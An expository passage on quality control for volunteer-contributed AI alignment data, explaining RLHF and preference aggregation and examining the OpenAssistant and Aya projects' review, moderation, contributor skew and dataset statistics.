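# Quality control for volunteer-made AI alignment data

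## What volunteer alignment data is and how it goes wrong

Volunteer alignment data consists of the prompts, answers, ratings and rankings that unpaid people produce and that developers use to train or evaluate AI systems, mostly chatbots. A volunteer might write a question, write the reply that a good assistant would give, or read two replies and mark the better one. The companies behind the most popular chatbots pay professionals for this work and rarely publish the resulting data. Open projects try to build a public equivalent with volunteers, and some have been large. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes one in which more than 13,500 volunteers wrote and rated chatbot conversations.

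Unlike an employer, an open volunteer project cannot withhold pay or order anyone to finish a task, and it often does not know who its contributors are. It needs other ways to keep bad data out. Many well-tested methods come from encyclopedias, maps and galaxy catalogues, where someone can check a contribution against facts about the world. Much alignment data records what people prefer, which cannot be checked this way.

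### How human judgments train a chatbot

After its first training, on a very large body of text, a language model does little except continue text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of one such model completing a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model supplied George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling and an international convention on plant varieties.

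Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) helps turn such a model into an assistant. Developers first train the model further on example conversations until it can follow a request. They then show people two or more answers to the same prompt and record which one each person prefers. They use these records, called preference data, to train a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single score. Finally, the assistant writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The reward model replaces the human judges in this last step, so a mistake in their data can affect answers that none of them saw.

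Developers ask for comparisons because, as Lambert notes, telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. The usual way to get from comparisons to scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that turns pairwise wins and losses into one score per item. If answer A has score a and answer B has score b, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

where P is the probability that a person prefers A. Suppose a is 2 and b is 1. The gap is 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and the probability comes out at 1/1.37, or 73%. Scores of 12 and 11 would also give 73%, since only the gap counts, and equal scores give 50%. (The same arithmetic can rank whole chatbots, with one score per chatbot.)

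Training runs the formula in the other direction. Developers adjust the reward model until its probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible. Each record pulls on the gap with a force equal to the probability that the model currently gives to the opposite choice. At a gap of 1, a vote for A pushes the gap up with force 0.27 and a vote for B pushes it down with force 0.73. If 73 people chose A and 27 chose B, the two sides cancel out and the gap stays near 1. Nothing in this calculation depends on why 27 people chose B. They may have honestly liked it more, or clicked without reading, or set out to wreck the dataset, and the scores end up the same. (Versions with a separate term for each rater exist, but the standard form pools everyone.)

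RLHF is now one of several training stages. For mathematics and code, developers also train against automatic checks of the answer, and Lambert reports that models now write better example answers than most people can supply at scale. Human preferences have kept more of their value than human-written answers, and leading labs still treat them as a competitive advantage. Lambert lists as an open question whether volunteers' preferences differ from those of professionals.

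### Facts and preferences

A factual label, such as the name of the president of the United States, is a claim about the world, so a project can compare it with a known answer and count the errors. A preference label is meant to record what the person who gave it thinks, and it is wrong when it doesn't. For example, Lambert asked two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish and put the results side by side, and there is no known answer to which poem is better.

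Many tasks fall somewhere between fact and taste. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) uses a scale that runs from counting how often the name Susan appears in a document, through saying what an ambiguous photograph shows, to deciding whether a remark is sexist. Two people who count different numbers of Susans cannot both be right, but two who disagree about the remark may each be drawing accurately on their own experience and beliefs. A single comparison can also mix fact and taste. If both answers to a factual question are wrong, a careful person may still prefer the less wrong one, so the winning answer in preference data is not necessarily true.

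People can honestly disagree for ordinary reasons. In an example from *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one user wants a detailed answer and another finds it too long. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) manually examined split votes in two preference datasets and traced some to formatting, some to personal taste and some to differing views on when and how a chatbot should refuse a request. People also disagree because their values differ. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a user who writes about struggling with a loss. Some people want a reply that draws on their faith, while others want a secular one. The paper's survey of 15,000 people in five countries found wide differences of this sort within every country.

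So neither a split vote nor agreement proves whether work is good or bad. Kraus and Kroll retell the story of researchers who sorted television programmes by how violent they were and worked hard to make their coders agree. The coders did agree, but they put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

The most obvious quality filter is to drop people who often disagree with the majority. This mostly removes mistakes when the labels are factual, but it can remove people with minority tastes when the labels are preferences. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) points to earlier evidence that majority voting under-represents some social groups. Keeping everything is no better, because people also get tired and misread instructions on subjective tasks, as Kraus and Kroll insist. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) offers a partial solution by separating systematic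 variation, which a model can learn, from random variation. To use that distinction, a project needs several judgments from the same person or from similar people, so a single vote from someone it knows nothing about is not enough.

### Five problems

Vandalism covers every bad-faith contribution, from spam and trolling to organised vote rigging. For example, *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (2022) describes users deliberately trying to teach public chatbots bad behaviour. *BlenderBot 3* (2022), a report on a publicly deployed chatbot, divides users into helpers and trolls. Its main finding on trolls is that filters work better when they use a user's whole record instead of a single message, because trolls tend to be repeat offenders. To filter this way, a site must be able to recognise returning users.

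Careless contributors mean no harm, but they give the task too little attention for their answers to be informative. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for people who had rated an identical exchange more than once in PRISM, a public dataset with ratings up to 100. In one exchange, the chatbot merely repeated the user's prompt. The same person rated it 1 on one occasion and 47 on another, and the 47 suggests that the person had not read it that time.

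Inconsistency has other causes, though. Another rater scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100, and it is hard to say how a careful rater would score a greeting. Ghafouri and colleagues think people often have no preference to report, and note that inconsistency persists among raters who pass attention checks. Inconsistent ratings also don't simply average out. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, the more consistent half of the raters scored prompts about 13 points more harmful on a 100-point scale. Dropping the highly inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts.

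Text pasted from a chatbot is a newer problem in tasks that ask people to write. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers who collect free text online. Of the 100 with direct experience, 44 had seen chatbot text in their data. The true rate is probably higher, since the most experienced researchers reported it most often and reliable detection is not yet feasible. The usual clues are a recognisable style and a suspiciously fast answer. Most of this evidence comes from paid platforms, where speed earns money, but people use chatbots elsewhere too. Nine of the researchers admitted to using generative AI to fill in parts of the survey itself. Pasted text may read well, but it tends to be more uniform than what people write, and a developer who wants model text can generate it without volunteers.

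Losing contributors does damage more slowly. Retention means whether people come back after their first contributions, and unpaid people have little to keep them. *Hotter and Colder* (Friðriksdóttir, Nielsen and Einarsson, 2025) recruited 170 people, with a prize draw but no wages, to judge Icelandic blog comments on 25 tasks such as spotting toxicity and sarcasm. Participation fell for tasks later in the sequence, so those tasks got fewer labels. The researchers suspect fatigue and name lack of pay as a likely cause of the imbalance.

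When most people leave early, the few who stay supply most of the data, a pattern called contributor skew. In the Icelandic project, annotators gave a mean of 113.7 labels but a median of 27.5. These core contributors are often also the most careful, so every label may be fine, unlike in cases of vandalism or carelessness. The risk is that the dataset takes on their tastes and blind spots. Skew can occur in paid work too. Zhang and colleagues note that 115 people labelled Anthropic's HH dataset, an early collection of chatbot comparisons, but 28 of them supplied most of the preferences.

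### Measuring skew

Two numbers measure skew better than a headcount. The top-k share is the fraction of the data from the k most active contributors. The effective number of contributors is one divided by the sum of the contributors' squared shares, which is the number of equal contributors that would produce the same concentration. If 1,000 people each supply 0.1% of the data, the effective number is 1,000.

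If ten of the 1,000 people instead supply 5% each and the other 990 split the remaining half equally, the top-10 share is 50%. For the effective number, the ten core contributors add 10 × 0.05² = 0.025 to the sum of squares. The other 990, with shares of about 0.05% each, add only about 0.00025 in total. The sum is 0.02525, and one divided by that is 39.6, so the project is as concentrated as one with about 40 equal contributors. In pooled training, each core contributor counts as much as 99 of the others combined.

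Both numbers are worth reporting because either can mislead alone. Suppose one person supplies half the data and 999 people split the rest. The top-10 share barely changes, to just over 50%, but the effective number drops from about 40 to 4. Neither number measures variety of opinion, so forty students from one university score the same as forty people from forty countries. Both also count accounts, so one person with ten accounts is counted as ten people.

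### What a paid project can check

Community Alignment, the dataset that Zhang and colleagues built at Meta in 2025, is an example of funded quality control. It holds 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, who earned between $28 and $90 an hour. They shared the work fairly evenly, with a mean of about 65 comparisons per person and a median of 67.

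Everyone started with a training phase of ten tasks, each a conversation of several turns. Of the training tasks, 9.4% were attention tests, in which only one reply was relevant to the prompt. For example, the prompt might ask for a school science essay, while the other replies offered a recipe, a joke and advice on booking a cruise. Anyone who failed two or more tests had to leave. Annotators also explained each choice in writing, and trained auditors graded a random sample of the explanations. The organisers grouped people into queues of 500. A queue could start the real work only after its members had passed 85% of their attention tests and at least 85% of their audited explanations had earned a medium or high grade.

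During the main collection, the organisers asked for written reasons for 28% of annotations. They removed people whose reasons were repeatedly poor, who copied and pasted them, or who seemed to be using AI to write them. Over the whole project, they removed more than 350 annotators, roughly a tenth of the workforce, for failing several checks.

None of these checks compares a person's choice with the majority's. The instructions told annotators to rely only on their personal opinion, and the tests checked for attention and effort. An attention test is a gold question, a task with a known answer that organisers mix in with the others. Zhang and colleagues wrote one for a preference task by making three of the four replies irrelevant, so the choice hardly depended on taste.

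An open volunteer project can copy the attention tests almost unchanged, since software can insert and score them. The training phase is harder to copy because volunteers, unlike annotators on an hourly wage, would have to practise unpaid before they contributed anything. One or two practice tasks are probably realistic, but ten probably aren't. A project also can't hold back a queue of 500 when people arrive one at a time, but it can set a newcomer's labels aside until that person has passed a few tests.

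A volunteer project can ask people to explain their choices, but this helps only in part, because somebody has to read the explanations and a chatbot can produce a plausible one in seconds. Removing bad contributors is also less effective than in paid work. A vendor that sets pay by country and education level has to know who its workers are, but a volunteer whose account is removed may open another. An open project cannot recruit from particular groups on demand, as a paid one can. When the first wave of Community Alignment drew too few people from some groups, the organisers paid for a second wave aimed at those groups, and still missed their target for education.

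Ghafouri and colleagues suggest showing people a few items twice to see whether their answers match, which may suit volunteers better than most of these checks. It works for preferences because it doesn't require a right answer, and it adds only a few clicks for each volunteer. It depends on recognising the same person later, so it won't work for one-time anonymous visitors. Handling the inconsistent people it finds is less straightforward, because dropping them moved the harm ratings in one direction. Ghafouri and colleagues also leave open whether a reward model trained on the remaining data would be any better.

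## OpenAssistant: volunteers write and rank chatbot conversations

OpenAssistant was an attempt to build an open counterpart to ChatGPT from volunteers' work. It began in December 2022, a few weeks after ChatGPT came out. The Decoder, a news site, names its founders as Andreas Köpf, Yannic Kilcher, Huu Nguyen and Christoph Schuhmann. They worked with LAION, a non-profit that publishes open datasets. In the Super Data Science Podcast's *OpenAssistant* (2023), Kilcher, who runs a popular YouTube channel on machine learning, said that open developers had nothing close to ChatGPT, and that OpenAI's paper on an earlier model suggested they mainly lacked data from humans. The team therefore built a website to collect that data.

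The earliest message in the dataset dates from 16 January 2023, and the team released its first data and models on 15 April. Kilcher (2023) announced the release in *OpenAssistant RELEASED! The world's best open-source Chat AI!* and counted more than 600,000 data points. Stanley (2023), another member of the team, described the same release as over 50,000 pairs of instructions and responses. The paper by Kilcher and colleagues has the fullest breakdown, with 161,443 messages in 35 languages and 461,292 quality ratings. These came from more than 13,500 volunteers, who completed over 625,000 tasks, or about 46 each on average.

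The message count makes the dataset look bigger than it is for most purposes. Of the 66,497 conversations that volunteers started, 52,159 consisted of a single prompt that was still waiting for an answer. Only 10,968 were complete, and these held 92,365 messages. Writing an opening question was a popular task, while a good answer often took some research. (Models wrote 8,576 of the messages, and the dataset labels them as synthetic.)

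### From a prompt to a finished tree

The project stored each conversation as a tree. One volunteer's prompt is the root, alternative answers branch off it, and follow-up questions branch off the answers. Volunteers did one small task at a time, such as writing a single reply or reviewing someone else's. Kilcher and colleagues chose this design partly so that a volunteer who quit after five minutes would still have finished something usable.

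The documentation for OpenAssistant's final data release, *Open Assistant Conversations Dataset Release 2 (OASST2)*, shows part of one finished tree. It starts with the question of why we can't divide by zero, which gets two answers. Someone replies to one of them that maths is confusing and brings up irrational numbers, and that reply gets further answers. The team changed its settings during collection, but under the settings published with the paper, a tree like this would develop as follows.

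Three volunteers review the prompt before anyone answers it. They say whether it is spam and whether it breaks the guidelines, for instance by containing hate speech or personal information, and they can rate qualities such as creativity on a five-point scale. The acceptance threshold is 0.6, so if each review counts as a plain yes or no, the prompt needs at least two approvals. Accepted prompts then enter a lottery, because at most 100 trees can be active at once. The site stops asking for new prompts in a language when more than 1,000 are waiting.

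Volunteers then write up to two answers to the prompt, one follow-up to each answer, and up to two answers to each follow-up. This makes 1 + 2 + 2 + 4 = 9 messages, the target size. Every reply gets three reviews with the same threshold of 0.6, and three people rank each set of competing answers. If nothing goes wrong, the tree takes 9 writing tasks, 27 reviews and 9 rankings, so 36 of the 45 tasks, or 80%, are checks of other people's work. Most of this checking comes from redundancy, which means having several people judge the same item independently. The team cared so much about prompts because a bad one that passes review can waste dozens of tasks.

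Volunteers can also red-flag any message. The software automatically removes a reply with more than four red flags, and it takes a prompt's whole tree out of production if the prompt has more than four. It halts a tree when more than 25 people have skipped replying to one of its messages. This takes little effort and helps find prompts that nobody wants to answer, though a very hard question could presumably trigger it too.

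The copy of the first release on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets, includes an example of trolling. In February 2023 someone answered a Spanish prompt with a joke recipe that involved heating the pan to 25,000 degrees and doing something obscene with a potato. The reply failed a review by three people, collected 12 thumbs-down and 11 red flags, and is marked "deleted". The rest of the conversation tree went into the finished data.

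Volunteer moderators handle the remaining problems. They read user reports and can delete a single message or everything a person has written. Deleted messages stay in the database but are left out of the training exports. LAION's *Get Message Tree State*, part of the software's documentation, lists separate end states for trees rejected in review and trees halted by moderators. By November 2023, 1,708 trees had been rejected and 3,089 had been halted, either by moderators or automatically.

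Of the 208,584 messages in the final release, 19,296 (about 9%) had failed review or been deleted. This is not an estimate of vandalism, because OpenAssistant says a wrong language tag was a frequent reason for deletion, and an honest volunteer can easily forget to change a language setting.

### Points, leaderboards and the Trollboard

The project couldn't pay volunteers, so it gave them points. The points counted toward daily, weekly, monthly and all-time leaderboards, and enough of them raised a volunteer's level. Writing an answer earned more points than writing a prompt because it took more effort. In its introduction for newcomers, *Open Assistant*, the project also promised merchandise to top contributors.

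Volunteers who wrote an answer got some points for the task and could get many more later if reviewers accepted the answer and rankers placed it highly. They could lose points if others marked it as spam or voted it down. LAION's *Get Leaderboard* shows that the site counted accepted prompts and replies separately, along with how often a person's replies ranked first, second or third. It also recorded streaks, a common way to get people to return every day.

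Deferring points gives volunteers less reason to flood the site with junk. It should work well for questions like the one about dividing by zero, where other volunteers can spot a wrong answer. For a poem or personal advice, it encourages people to write to the taste of whichever volunteers are active. The leaderboards also reward volume, and none of the published settings caps how much one person can contribute. This probably increased contributor skew, but Kilcher and colleagues did not compare results with and without points, so the effect of points on quality and skew is unknown.

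The Trollboard, which only moderators could see, ranked users by the negative labels, reports and down-votes on their contributions. A moderator could start with the worst-looking accounts and review everything they had posted. BlenderBot 3's designers had likewise found that a user's whole record is more informative than a single message. Kilcher and colleagues say the Trollboard was effective at making up for the small number of moderators, but they give no figures.

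Complaint totals grow with activity, so unless the site corrected for this, a prolific contributor with a normal rate of complaints could rank above a troll who had posted three times. People with unpopular opinions could also rank high, which is a good reason to leave the final decision to a human.

### Turning three rankings into one

When three people rank the same answers and disagree, a project needs a consensus rule, a procedure that turns several judgments into one. OpenAssistant used a variant of ranked pairs, a voting method also known as Tideman's method. In simplified form it works like this:

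1. For every pair of answers, count how many rankers put each one above the other.
2. Sort the winning results by strength, with the most lopsided first.
3. Go down the list and lock in each result, but skip any that would create a circle, such as A above B, B above C and C above A.
4. Put first the answer that no locked result places below another. Remove it and repeat with the rest.

Suppose two people rank three answers in the order A, B, C and a third person ranks them B, A, C. All three people put A and B above C, and two of them put A above B. The method locks in the two unanimous results first, then A above B, which creates no circle. Nothing beats A, so A comes first. Of the remaining two answers, B beats C, so the final order is A, B, C.

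This is the order the first two people submitted, and the third person's ranking could not have changed it. If two of three rankers give the same order, each of their pairwise choices has at least two votes out of three. These choices can't form a cycle because they come from a single ranking, so the method locks them all in. Two people who agree can therefore settle an order without coordinating or acting in bad faith.

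The method's rule for resolving circles does little at this scale. With only two answers to compare, ranked pairs is a plain majority vote. With three answers and three rankers, a circle can occur. If the rankings are ABC, BCA and CAB, for example, most rankers prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Any single ranking can agree with at most two of the three preferences in a circle, so three rankings give them at most six votes in total. Each preference needs at least two votes to win, so each must win by exactly two to one. There is then no weakest result to skip, and the outcome depends on how the software breaks ties. Ranked pairs becomes more useful with more rankers or more answers.

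Merging also loses information. The released data gives each answer's final rank, so a two-to-one vote looks the same as a unanimous one. The reward model learns from these ranks, using the Bradley-Terry formula on every pair. If 73% of people prefer A to B, a majority of three randomly chosen people will prefer A about 82% of the time. A model trained on many pairs like this would learn a reward gap between A and B of about 1.5, instead of the 1 it would learn from individual votes.

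How much this matters depends on what the rankers disagreed about. Community Alignment, the paid project at Meta, told its annotators to rely only on their personal opinion, but OpenAssistant told its volunteers to set aside their personal beliefs and rank answers by how well they followed the guidelines, with factual accuracy and helpfulness first. Volunteers were also supposed to penalise missing warnings, ignore length, and rank an answer that admitted ignorance below a correct one and above a wrong one.

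With instructions like these, many disagreements are mistakes about a shared standard, so outvoting the occasional dissenting ranker is reasonable. But the guidelines also ask for a friendly tone and for replies that are concise but include further details, and people will weigh these differently. The team justified merging the rankings by pointing to the large variation in human preferences. When rankers disagree because their preferences differ, the ranked pairs method leaves the minority view out of the merged ranking.

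### What the toxicity scores show

To check the moderation, Kilcher and colleagues used Detoxify, a publicly available model, to score the toxicity of 74,781 messages in English, Spanish, Russian, French and Italian, leaving out unfinished trees. They then compared the removed messages with the kept ones.

| Average score | 3,422 deleted messages | 71,359 retained messages |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 4.625% | 0.988% |
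| Obscenity | 1.965% | 0.574% |
| Threat | 0.411% | 0.102% |
| Insult | 2.085% | 0.715% |
| Attack on an identity | 0.651% | 0.121% |
| Sexually explicit | 1.39% | 0.177% |

Deleted messages score higher in every row, nearly five times as high for toxicity and nearly eight times as high for explicit content. Kilcher and colleagues take this as a demonstration that the moderation worked. It shows at least that reviewers and moderators did not delete at random, since they removed toxic messages more often than others.

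The comparison is much weaker evidence of how many bad messages got through. Read as probabilities, the scores imply about 158 toxic messages among the deleted ones and about 705 among the retained ones. The second number is probably too high, because tiny scores on 71,359 mostly harmless messages add up, and some of what Detoxify marks as toxic may be legitimate, such as a question about an insult. Still, the comparison can't rule out that most of the toxic text stayed in. Checking this would require someone to read a random sample of the retained messages.

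Detoxify also misses most of what a quality check should find. The average deleted message has a low score, and Kilcher and colleagues suggest that people removed many messages for factual errors or poor grammar. Other messages were deleted only because they sat below a deleted one in the tree. Even the joke recipe with the potato, which volunteers easily identified, scored just 21% for toxicity and less than 1% for sexually explicit content. A polite answer with a factual error would score close to zero, and Detoxify can't score rankings, so it can't detect careless ones.

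The only other direct evidence on quality is a survey of 270 contributors, in which 59% agreed that the messages they rated or ranked were really high quality and 11% disagreed. Most respondents had liked the project enough to stay, so the survey probably overstates the quality.

### Text pasted from ChatGPT

OpenAssistant collected human-written answers at a time when volunteers could easily submit ChatGPT's text instead. The guidelines prohibited pasting text from other sources and named ChatGPT specifically. The team banned users it caught and deleted their contributions. It also searched for phrases that suggested generated text, such as "as a large language model" or a mention of the September 2021 knowledge cutoff, and removed the messages that contained them. Ordinary down-votes were meant to catch bland text that the search missed.

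The team acknowledged that these measures couldn't remove everything and that anyone using the data might need to filter it again. A phrase search only catches people who paste without reading, since deleting one sentence gets past it. Votes don't reliably catch pasted answers either. ChatGPT's answers in early 2023 were usually polite, well organised and careful about warnings, which is what the guidelines asked for. A pasted answer might well have ranked above one written honestly by a human and earned the volunteer who pasted it more points.

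Nobody knows how much of the dataset came from ChatGPT. Hugging Face's *The Hugging Chat AI Linked me to openai.com* describes a chatbot, based on an OpenAssistant model, that sent a user to OpenAI's website. A staff member guessed that the training was responsible. This is weak evidence that the dataset contains ChatGPT text, because the underlying model had also been trained on a large part of the internet.

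Developers still filter by phrase, though with a different aim. *Apertus* (2025), the report on an open multilingual model, describes removing names such as "OpenAI", "Anthropic" and "Open Assistant" so that the new model doesn't copy another assistant's style or get confused about its own origin. Names are much easier to filter than a writing style.

### The models that came out of it

The team used the data to train several existing language models. Kilcher and colleagues write that the trained models consistently beat the originals, but their numbers are a little more mixed. On an average of seven standard language tests, Falcon 40B rose from 72.3 to 74.0 after training on the top-ranked conversations, while Pythia 12B was essentially unchanged, going from 60.33 to 60.28. A version of Meta's LLaMA with 30 billion parameters scored 68.0, slightly above the 67.2 of a base model twice its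 size.

The comparison most relevant to the rankings is between a version of LLaMA 30B trained only on example conversations and one that also went through reinforcement learning, with a reward model trained on the volunteers' merged rankings.

| | Language tests | Rating by an AI judge | OpenAI Evals | HumanEval (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example conversations only | 68.03 | 979 | 0.52 | 0.20 |
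| With reinforcement learning | 68.51 | 1068 | 0.51 | 0.15 |
| ChatGPT | not given | 1110 | 0.87 | 0.72 |

Reinforcement learning clearly improved scores in one evaluation, where a language model compared the answers of different chatbots, and lowered them in programming. In its InstructGPT work, OpenAI had reported large and uniform gains from the same step.

Kilcher and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from whose answers people ranked. OpenAI's annotators ranked answers from its own model. OpenAssistant's volunteers ranked each other's answers, because the project was already collecting those rankings to filter out spam and pick good conversations. But during reinforcement learning, the reward model has to score the assistant's answers. It may have learned to distinguish lazy human answers from diligent ones, which is of little use when every answer is fluent and the differences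 are subtler. The team planned to test this by collecting rankings of its own model's answers.

This explanation is plausible, but the paper contains no experiment that isolates it. Noisy rankings or information lost in merging could also have contributed, and the benchmarks can't separate these causes. Testing how good the volunteers' judgments were would require having volunteers and paid annotators rank the same answers, then training otherwise identical models on each set of rankings.

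The abstract of the paper's first version, reprinted by Park (2023) in *Model*, reported a preference study in which OpenAssistant's answers won 48.3% of the time against 51.7% for ChatGPT. The abstract of the published version doesn't mention the study.

### Who took part

The survey went out on the project's Discord server, a chat community for contributors. Of the 270 people who answered, 89.1% identified as male, and the median age was 26. Their education and knowledge of AI varied a lot. About 41% had never contributed to a community project before. Over 95% were glad they had taken part, though about 41% found the tasks repetitive.

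These 270 people are about 2% of the volunteers. Kilcher and colleagues point out that the survey favours people who use Discord and were active when the announcement appeared, and that active contributors were more likely to reply. Someone who wrote two prompts and never came back probably didn't see the announcement. This bias may matter less than usual for questions about whose views the data contains, since active people also supplied more of the data. But the survey doesn't weight answers by contribution, so it can't show what share of the messages or rankings came from men in their twenties.

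Recruitment affected the mix of languages in the dataset. In the final release, 41% of messages are in English and 23% in Spanish, compared with 8% in Russian. Kilcher and colleagues credit the Spanish share to publicity from well-known figures in Spanish-language machine learning, and thank one of them, Carlos Santana, for promoting the site widely. Because contributors to an open project are people who happen to hear about it, a few popular videos can substantially change a dataset's composition.

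The paper reports that a small number of power users supplied a significant proportion of the contributions. It includes a chart of contributions by user, but there is no good number for the skew. Kilcher and colleagues think the data probably over-represents those users' values and interests, and they say the effect of this imbalance needs further research. Later sections cover experiments on this question.

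Every message in the release has an anonymous code for its author, so anyone can easily count messages per author and calculate the top-10 share or the effective number of contributors. Either figure would be better than a chart, but nobody appears to have published either.

Even that calculation would cover only the writing, because the released records don't identify the raters or rankers. They give only the average of each rating, the number of people behind it and the final rank of each answer. The reward model learns from the rankings, so the skew that matters most for it can't be measured from these files. The files also can't be used to find raters who contradict themselves, or to tell a consistent minority taste from random clicking. Publishing an anonymous code for the ranker with each individual ranking would have solved these problems with little effort, but it would also have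 made it easier to piece together a profile of a person's opinions.

### Closure and later use

On 24 October 2023 Kilcher announced in a video that the project was over. According to Willison's summary, *OpenAssistant is Completed*, the organisers considered the project a success because other teams had used the data, but they could no longer justify the effort of running the servers and the moderation teams. A team member, replying to JuliaBonita's complaint *The Biggest Problem with Open Assistant Right Now*, said more bluntly that the founders all had jobs, companies or other projects, and that too few qualified volunteers wanted to take over the management.

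Ordinary contributors had been leaving as well. A community member wrote on the project's GitHub page that many people had lost interest after doing a lot of work, and Kilcher told the podcast in November that interest had waned. Contributions did fall. The project gathered 161,443 messages in the three months before the April release and only about 47,000 in the nearly seven months after it, so the daily rate fell by more than 85%. The lottery and other limits may explain some of the drop, but the number of finished trees also grew slowly, from 10,968 to 13,854.

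Quality control makes this kind of decline worse. Each new message needs several reviews, and the site needs moderators every day, however many messages it receives. When volunteers leave, the remaining volunteers must either do more checking for each conversation they finish or lower the standard.

The final data came out after the close and contains 208,584 messages, the last from 5 November 2023. Developers still use parts of it. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models, lists 6,800 OpenAssistant prompts in the training data for the smaller model and 6,647 for the larger one. Models wrote the reasoning that accompanies these prompts. The volunteers' share is small, since one set of Python programming tasks in the same mixture has more than 466,000 entries. *Search From the Start* (2026) trains on a sample from the same family of datasets, which may include some OpenAssistant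 prompts.

In both cases, the questions are the useful part. *A Survey of LLM Prompt Datasets* (2025) treats the first release the same way, keeping 22,079 English prompts out of its 161,443 messages. This fits Lambert's point that models now write the better answers. The rankings have become less useful for another reason. They compare human answers from 2023 with each other, but a developer today needs to know which of two strong model answers people prefer.

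Volunteers also wrote more prompts than the project could use. Prompts need less checking than answers because a question can be useful without fact-checking. Developers who have a model write the answers can also use prompts that were not drawn in the lottery. The final release includes a separate file of 64,592 accepted prompts, nearly five times the number of finished conversations.

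## Aya: when one or two people supply a whole language

OpenAssistant accepted contributions in 35 languages, but most of its messages were in English or Spanish. Aya, a volunteer project run by Cohere For AI, Cohere's non-profit research lab, set out to cover languages that chatbots handle badly. *Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, 2024) reports 2,997 registered users in 119 countries and 204,114 prompt-answer pairs in 65 languages. Only about 2% of the pairs are in English.

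The pairs contain example answers with ratings. Contributors did not choose between two competing answers to a prompt, so the data suits the stage of training in which a model learns to follow requests. The team trained its own chatbot on about 199,500 of the pairs (*Aya Model*, 2024). Other developers have used them since. *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on a family of open models, lists 100,000 Aya prompts for training on example answers and 32,210 for preference training.

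### Writing, editing and rating

The site offered three tasks. In the writing task, volunteers wrote a prompt and answered it. In the editing task, they gave an existing prompt-answer pair a thumbs-up or thumbs-down and could then improve it. Some of these pairs came from other volunteers and some from older datasets, including about a million pairs that the team had machine-translated. In the rating task, volunteers compared an edited pair with its previous version and scored it from 1 (much worse) to 5 (much better). Speakers of a language reviewed each other's work.

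The team released a language only if it had at least 50 contributions, and an edit only if it changed at least five characters across the prompt and the answer. Neither threshold is a good measure of quality. One person could meet the first alone by submitting 50 pairs. The second was meant to exclude near-duplicates, but it also excludes small corrections that matter. Deleting "not" and the space after it changes only four characters, so the team would have left out an edit that corrected a false statement this way. It would still have released the false version, because it released every original pair in the languages it included.

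Reviewers' votes therefore had no effect on which original pairs went into the dataset. OpenAssistant, by contrast, set a minimum approval score for each message. Aya's original pairs had an average approval ratio of about 0.81, which suggests that roughly one vote in five was a thumbs-down. The release has 138,844 original pairs and 43,641 edits of them, so at most 31% of the original pairs received an edit large enough to count. Developers can't filter out the unpopular pairs afterwards either. Cohere For AI's *Aya Dataset*, the documentation published with the files, lists an anonymous code for each pair's author but no ratings.

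### How few people a language can have

The figure of 2,997 counts registrations, and far fewer people appear in the data. Each language had an average of 24.75 annotators, or about 1,600 across 65 languages, counting people once for each language they worked in. The published demographics file covers 1,456 contributors.

The median language had 15 annotators. In 12 languages, five people or fewer supplied everything. One person supplied all the Zulu data and one person supplied all the Sindhi data, so the effective number of contributors in each of these languages is 1. (An earlier passage in the paper names only Sindhi as having a single active annotator.)

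A language with few speakers online did not necessarily depend on one or two contributors. Malagasy has the most pairs of any language, 14,597, and its contributions are among the least skewed toward a few people. Kurdish has the fewest pairs, 79. English had 130 annotators, 95 of whom contributed to it as a second language.

A developer who trains a model on the Zulu pairs gets one person's spelling, interests and manners. A dictionary could settle some of these choices, but many are matters of judgment. In Yoruba, for example, the pronoun that roughly means "they" can also refer respectfully to one person, so a writer has to decide when a chatbot should use it that way. Singh and colleagues left such decisions to annotators, who followed the norms of their own communities. Data from dozens of annotators would show a range of habits, but when there is only one annotator, nothing in the data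 distinguishes a personal habit from a rule of the language.

The choice of topics can be equally narrow. Singh and colleagues warn that French data could contain plenty about the food and history of France but little about Québec, Togo or Senegal. Several reviewers from Paris might approve every pair about France, since each is correct on its own. Because these reviewers share a bias, adding more helps only if the new ones come from somewhere else.

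### Peer review without a second reader

Peer review needs at least two people. The only Zulu contributor could edit machine-translated pairs, but nobody else could catch that person's mistakes. Two contributors can check each other, but if they disagree about a word, nobody can break the tie. They also have a reason to be polite, because the rating page showed the editor's name, and in a language with two or three volunteers, a harsh rating could lead one of them to quit.

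OpenAssistant's standard of three independent reviews per message would need at least four people in each language, including the author. Several of Aya's languages could not have met it even if every volunteer had stayed to the end, and most didn't. Annotators were active for an average of five days. If that average held in a language with 15 annotators, somebody would have been active on at most 75 of the roughly 240 days of collection. Reviewers can check work submitted before they joined, but someone else has to check whatever arrives after they leave.

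Without enough reviewers, a lack of complaints is also hard to interpret. The project received no reports of hateful or offensive text in eight months, and Singh and colleagues consider the risk of such text low because people checked so much of the data. But the site had no button for flagging toxic text, and if a Zulu answer had been read only by the person who wrote it, nobody else could report it. Volunteers also could not correct a wrong language label.

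A second reader can find serious problems even in professional work. *Correcting FLORES Evaluation Dataset for Four African Languages* (2024) describes a new review of a widely used translation benchmark. The reviewers found much of the Hausa text incoherent or unclear and suspected that a machine had produced it. They also found that it used the standard Hausa alphabet inconsistently. Only someone who reads Hausa well could spot either problem.

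### 3,684 items in the wrong format

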